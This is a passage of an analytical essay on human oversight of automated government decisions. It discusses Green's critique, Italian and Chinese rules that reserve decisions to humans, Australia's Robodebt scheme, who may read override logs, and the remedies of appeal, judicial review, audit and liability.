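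### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green thinks that much current law, deliberately or not, creates crumple zones, where people take the blame for failures of automated systems they barely control. In a survey of 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms, 20 restricted or set conditions on decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 stressed that a person keeps discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

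Green makes two arguments against all three types. The first is that people are bad at the job these policies give them, because they follow wrong outputs, override right ones and give extra weight to whatever the tool measures. The second is that promising oversight does harm, because it reassures the public about tools that would otherwise face more scrutiny. An agency can praise its software as more objective than its staff and, when critics object, describe it as mere advice. Austria's employment service did this with a tool for deciding what help job seekers get, promoting its precision and also calling it a "second opinion".

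The first part of Green's argument now looks too sweeping, because the bail studies in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city suggest that oversight works in some places and fails in others. The second part doesn't depend on those results. If a tool is unjust even when it works as intended, perfect oversight wouldn't fix it, and could protect it from abolition by making it more respectable. But Green supports this with examples, which don't show how many agencies would have dropped a tool if they had been unable to promise human review.

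Green would keep humans in the decision but require the agency to justify the tool in two stages before using it. The agency would first write a report on whether the tool belongs in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the tool is. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous, open testing has shown the tool to be trustworthy.

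| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool not shown to be trustworthy** | People decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Tool shown to be trustworthy** | The tool decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the tool, the agency must also show that the combination is effective. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with ordinary participants and then with the officials who would use the tool, and continued monitoring after adoption. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology. City departments may not use it until the City Council has discussed a public report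 and voted.

Green's rule puts the burden of proof on the party that chose the tool, whereas the law on human oversight mostly puts it on the person who uses the tool. The rule is also hard to meet. A trial that compares misconduct rates can need nearly 1,400 people, and a county with 300 defendants a year would take more than four years to find them. Small agencies would have to pool their trials or rely on less demanding tests with planted errors. Delay also does harm if the tool is good. If the county in Grimon and Mills's child protection trial had spent two years on approvals, it would have missed the drop in injuries during that time. A sensible version of the rule would let an agency run a limited randomized trial in real cases as part of its evidence.

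### Someone to appeal against

One reply to Green is that the human is there mainly to keep the decision open to challenge, which doesn't depend on whether they catch errors. When an official decides, the person affected gets a dated decision with reasons, and someone who has the power to change it. Courts and tribunals are set up to review decisions, and lawyers have argued at length about whether a fully automated result counts as one.

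Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, gives the reply some support. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the official inquiry concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. People who disputed a debt had to deal with a website.

But the reply justifies less than it seems to, because an appeal needs a decision and a body that must defend it, and an agency can be that body without a named clerk. A human can add the power to listen and change the result, but not every human in the process has that power. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes assessors in Australia's aged care system who interview applicants and enter the data but cannot override the support package the program calculates. The reply is also compatible with Green's proposal, since a government could require evidence that oversight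 works and still keep an official in each case for people to argue with.

### Laws that reserve the decision to a person

Several governments require by law that a human make certain decisions. Italy's Law 132/2025 does so for courts and public administration. Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting court measures. Under Article 14, AI may only support the work of public officials, and the person who decides remains "the only one responsible" for the measures and procedures in which they used it.

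The wording on judges is strict about who decides, but it doesn't settle whether an Italian judge may read a model's draft before forming a view, or how closely the judge must check it. An official's position under Article 14 is worse, because "the only one responsible", taken literally, would make the official answer for the 120 errors that no one could have found in the file. That reading is probably too harsh, since Italy's constitution extends civil liability for officials' wrongful acts to the state. Article 14 also requires administrations to train their staff and take technical and organizational measures for responsible use, but with the people and money they already have.

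*Critical view of the introduction of artificial intelligence in the administrative procedure* (2025) similarly argues that the bill behind this law wrongly treats AI as a tool that does not penetrate the procedure around it. If an output shapes which facts an official looks at, it keeps much of its influence even when the final act is reserved to the official. The Italian Government sent the Senate a draft decree to implement the law in public administration and justice, which may provide more detail.

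In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions that bar AI from replacing judges, however far the technology advances, and allow its results to serve only as a reference. Under the opinions, the decision-maker is ultimately responsible. Judges and other users may choose whether to use AI assistance and may stop using it at any time, which amounts to an express right to disregard it.

Yet the same opinions allow AI results to be used as a reference in supervising judges, and they encourage software that warns when a ruling deviates, presumably from rulings in similar cases. A judge who switches off the assistant could therefore still trigger a warning. The opinions set no rule for what happens after a warning. One that only prompts the judge to reread the file could catch mistakes, but if warnings count in promotion reviews, the right to ignore the tool protects judges much less.

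When a judge or official reasonably relied on a bad output, neither country's text assigns any responsibility to the provider or to whoever set the framework. The Chinese opinions call for a mechanism to investigate responsibility for ethical risks, but give no details.

### Robodebt

Before Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency had long compared its records with tax data, and staff had looked into the mismatches. Robodebt removed the staff and used software that treated people's income as if they had earned it evenly over the period. The scheme had very little to do with AI, and Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calls it little more than the full automation of an existing process.

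Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software would average her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and count A$500 as unreported income in each fortnight she was on benefits, and she would have to prove otherwise.

The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The main fault was the averaging itself, a rule that someone had chosen. There was also no official in each case to take the blame. The claimants bore the consequences for more than three years.

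Almost every forum that could have held the government to account failed to do so. People who appealed to a tribunal often won. The department then rejected the tribunal's reasoning and carried on with everyone else, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts from the inquiry's findings. It also chose not to appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. Parliamentary committees, according to Carney, lacked the expert submissions and staff to find the legal flaw. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former deputy secretary of the social services department intentionally misled the investigation, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent member of parliament.

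A Federal Court case in November 2019 ended the scheme on a point of law. The government eventually had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. In June 2026, the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, roughly A$900 for each person with a debt if shared equally.

Consequences for individuals were slower and fewer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people in *Operation Myrtleford* and found that two, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015. Wilson and Brown report in *'Grossly disappointing'* that the commission did not refer either official for criminal charges and that it cleared Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others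 corrupt*, the commission attributed his failure to realize that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government nevertheless held that ministers of the former government "bear ultimate responsibility". It had taken office from those ministers, who were its political opponents, so it had an interest in saying this. Both positions can be right, because whether someone was corrupt is a much narrower question than who should answer for a policy. But no forum has imposed a consequence that matches the responsibility the government assigned to the former ministers.

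Green's proposal might have stopped Robodebt early. A published description of income averaging would have reached welfare lawyers before the first debt notice, and the flaw was easy for them to see. But the proposal would have depended on an honest report, and the officials who prepared the cabinet submission did not get honest information from their own colleagues.

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that when the government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. A new or existing body should have the power to audit automated systems. Departments should tell their leaders about significant tribunal rulings, and the tribunal should publish them. The report also recommended a legal duty to help the Ombudsman,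 and a change in the law so that agency heads can face a conduct inquiry after they leave.

Carney tested the resulting reforms by imagining a new scheme that was lawful but otherwise identical to Robodebt. The reforms leave people with individual grievances better off, but the new scheme's details could still stay secret, and the reforms do little about harm to a whole group. A lawful rule that is unfair or mathematically unsound might well survive further complaints.

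### Who may read the override log

A log of overrides can reveal a bad rule much sooner than a court case. If officials in a benefits office give duplicate wages as the reason for 120 of 300 overrides, the office should fix the wage data, without needing to know which officials wrote the entries. Green also recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. This requires knowing who made each decision, because differences between judges can produce the disparity, as they largely did in Kentucky.

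The same log can also create pressure to conform. A judge who expects a call from the chief judge after every departure from the tool has a new reason to follow it, whatever the evidence in the case. This threatens the independence that lets judges correct the tool. The override rate is also a poor measure of quality, as the bail studies showed.

A judge's override rate is also noisy. Suppose a court has 60 judges who each see 100 recommendations a year, and each has the same underlying tendency to override 18 percent of them. If the court questions anyone above 25 percent, it will question one or two judges through luck alone. The others will hear about it and may become more reluctant to override.

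In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' identities from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide. The ban protects judges from crude rankings, but it also obstructs outside research on whether different judges treat similar people differently.

It would be better to give different readers different information. The person affected should see the entry for their own case. The public should get totals by score, type of decision and demographic group, and the provider should get the reasons that concern its tool. A research office outside the judges' chain of command could hold the data on individual judges under code numbers and show each judge their own results in private. If a pattern suggests bias, someone should read the decisions behind it before any disciplinary step. A defendant who alleges bias could ask for an independent reviewer to do the comparison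 without releasing the judge's whole record.

Administrative officials have a weaker claim to work unsupervised, because their superiors are entitled to direct their work. A supervisor may therefore read individual entries, and should read some where the official agreed with the tool.

### Appeal, judicial review, audit and liability

A log leads to a remedy only if someone can act on it. In an appeal on the merits, a tribunal or higher authority re-examines the facts and can replace the decision. In judicial review, a court decides only whether the decision or the rule behind it was lawful. An audit covers many cases at once, and liability requires someone to pay for the harm.

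| Remedy | Who has to start it | What it can change | Where it works best | In Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal on the merits | The person affected | One decision | Errors that the file reveals | Individuals won, and the scheme continued |
| Judicial review | The person affected, usually with a lawyer | A decision, and in effect the practice behind it | An unlawful rule in the framework | Ended the scheme after more than three years |
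| Audit | An auditor or ombudsman | Often nothing directly, but it can expose a pattern | Errors invisible in a single case | The Ombudsman's investigation was misled |
| Liability | The people harmed, often as a group | Who bears the cost | Harm that a corrected decision can't undo | Compensation approved as late as 2026 |

Appeals are the most natural remedy when a decision-maker followed a wrong output, but most people never appeal. If a faulty rule affects 10,000 claimants and 2 percent of them appeal and win, the tribunal corrects 200 decisions and leaves 9,800 uncorrected. When a decision-maker wrongly ignores a sound output and the error favors the claimant, there may be no appeal, because the claimant has no reason to complain.

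Judicial review can reach the other 9,800 only if the cut-off is unlawful. A court must leave a lawful cut-off in place, even if it would have chosen a different one. The legislature would then have to change it, and to do that it needs to know that the cut-off exists.

Audit is the only remedy likely to find the faulty software update, because no claimant or official could detect it from a single file. An auditor who can copy the agency's data does not have to trust the agency's description of it. The Ombudsman's investigation showed why this access matters, so the Royal Commission wanted stronger powers to obtain information. Auditors who can only make recommendations still need a minister or court to act.

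The agency and the provider, which appeals usually leave out, can be held liable. Judges rarely are, and in the United States they are immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, allows claims against providers of defective software, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A family that loses two months of housing benefit because of a bad update would therefore usually have to claim against the agency. The agency can try to recover the money from the provider if its contract allows that, so the two should settle who pays for an undetectable error before the agency buys the tool.

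These remedies work better when one triggers another. An agency could be required to search its records for similar cases whenever a tribunal overturns three decisions on the same ground, and to tell an auditor how many it finds. In the example with 10,000 claimants, the search would begin after the third successful appeal, while most of the debts were still unpaid.
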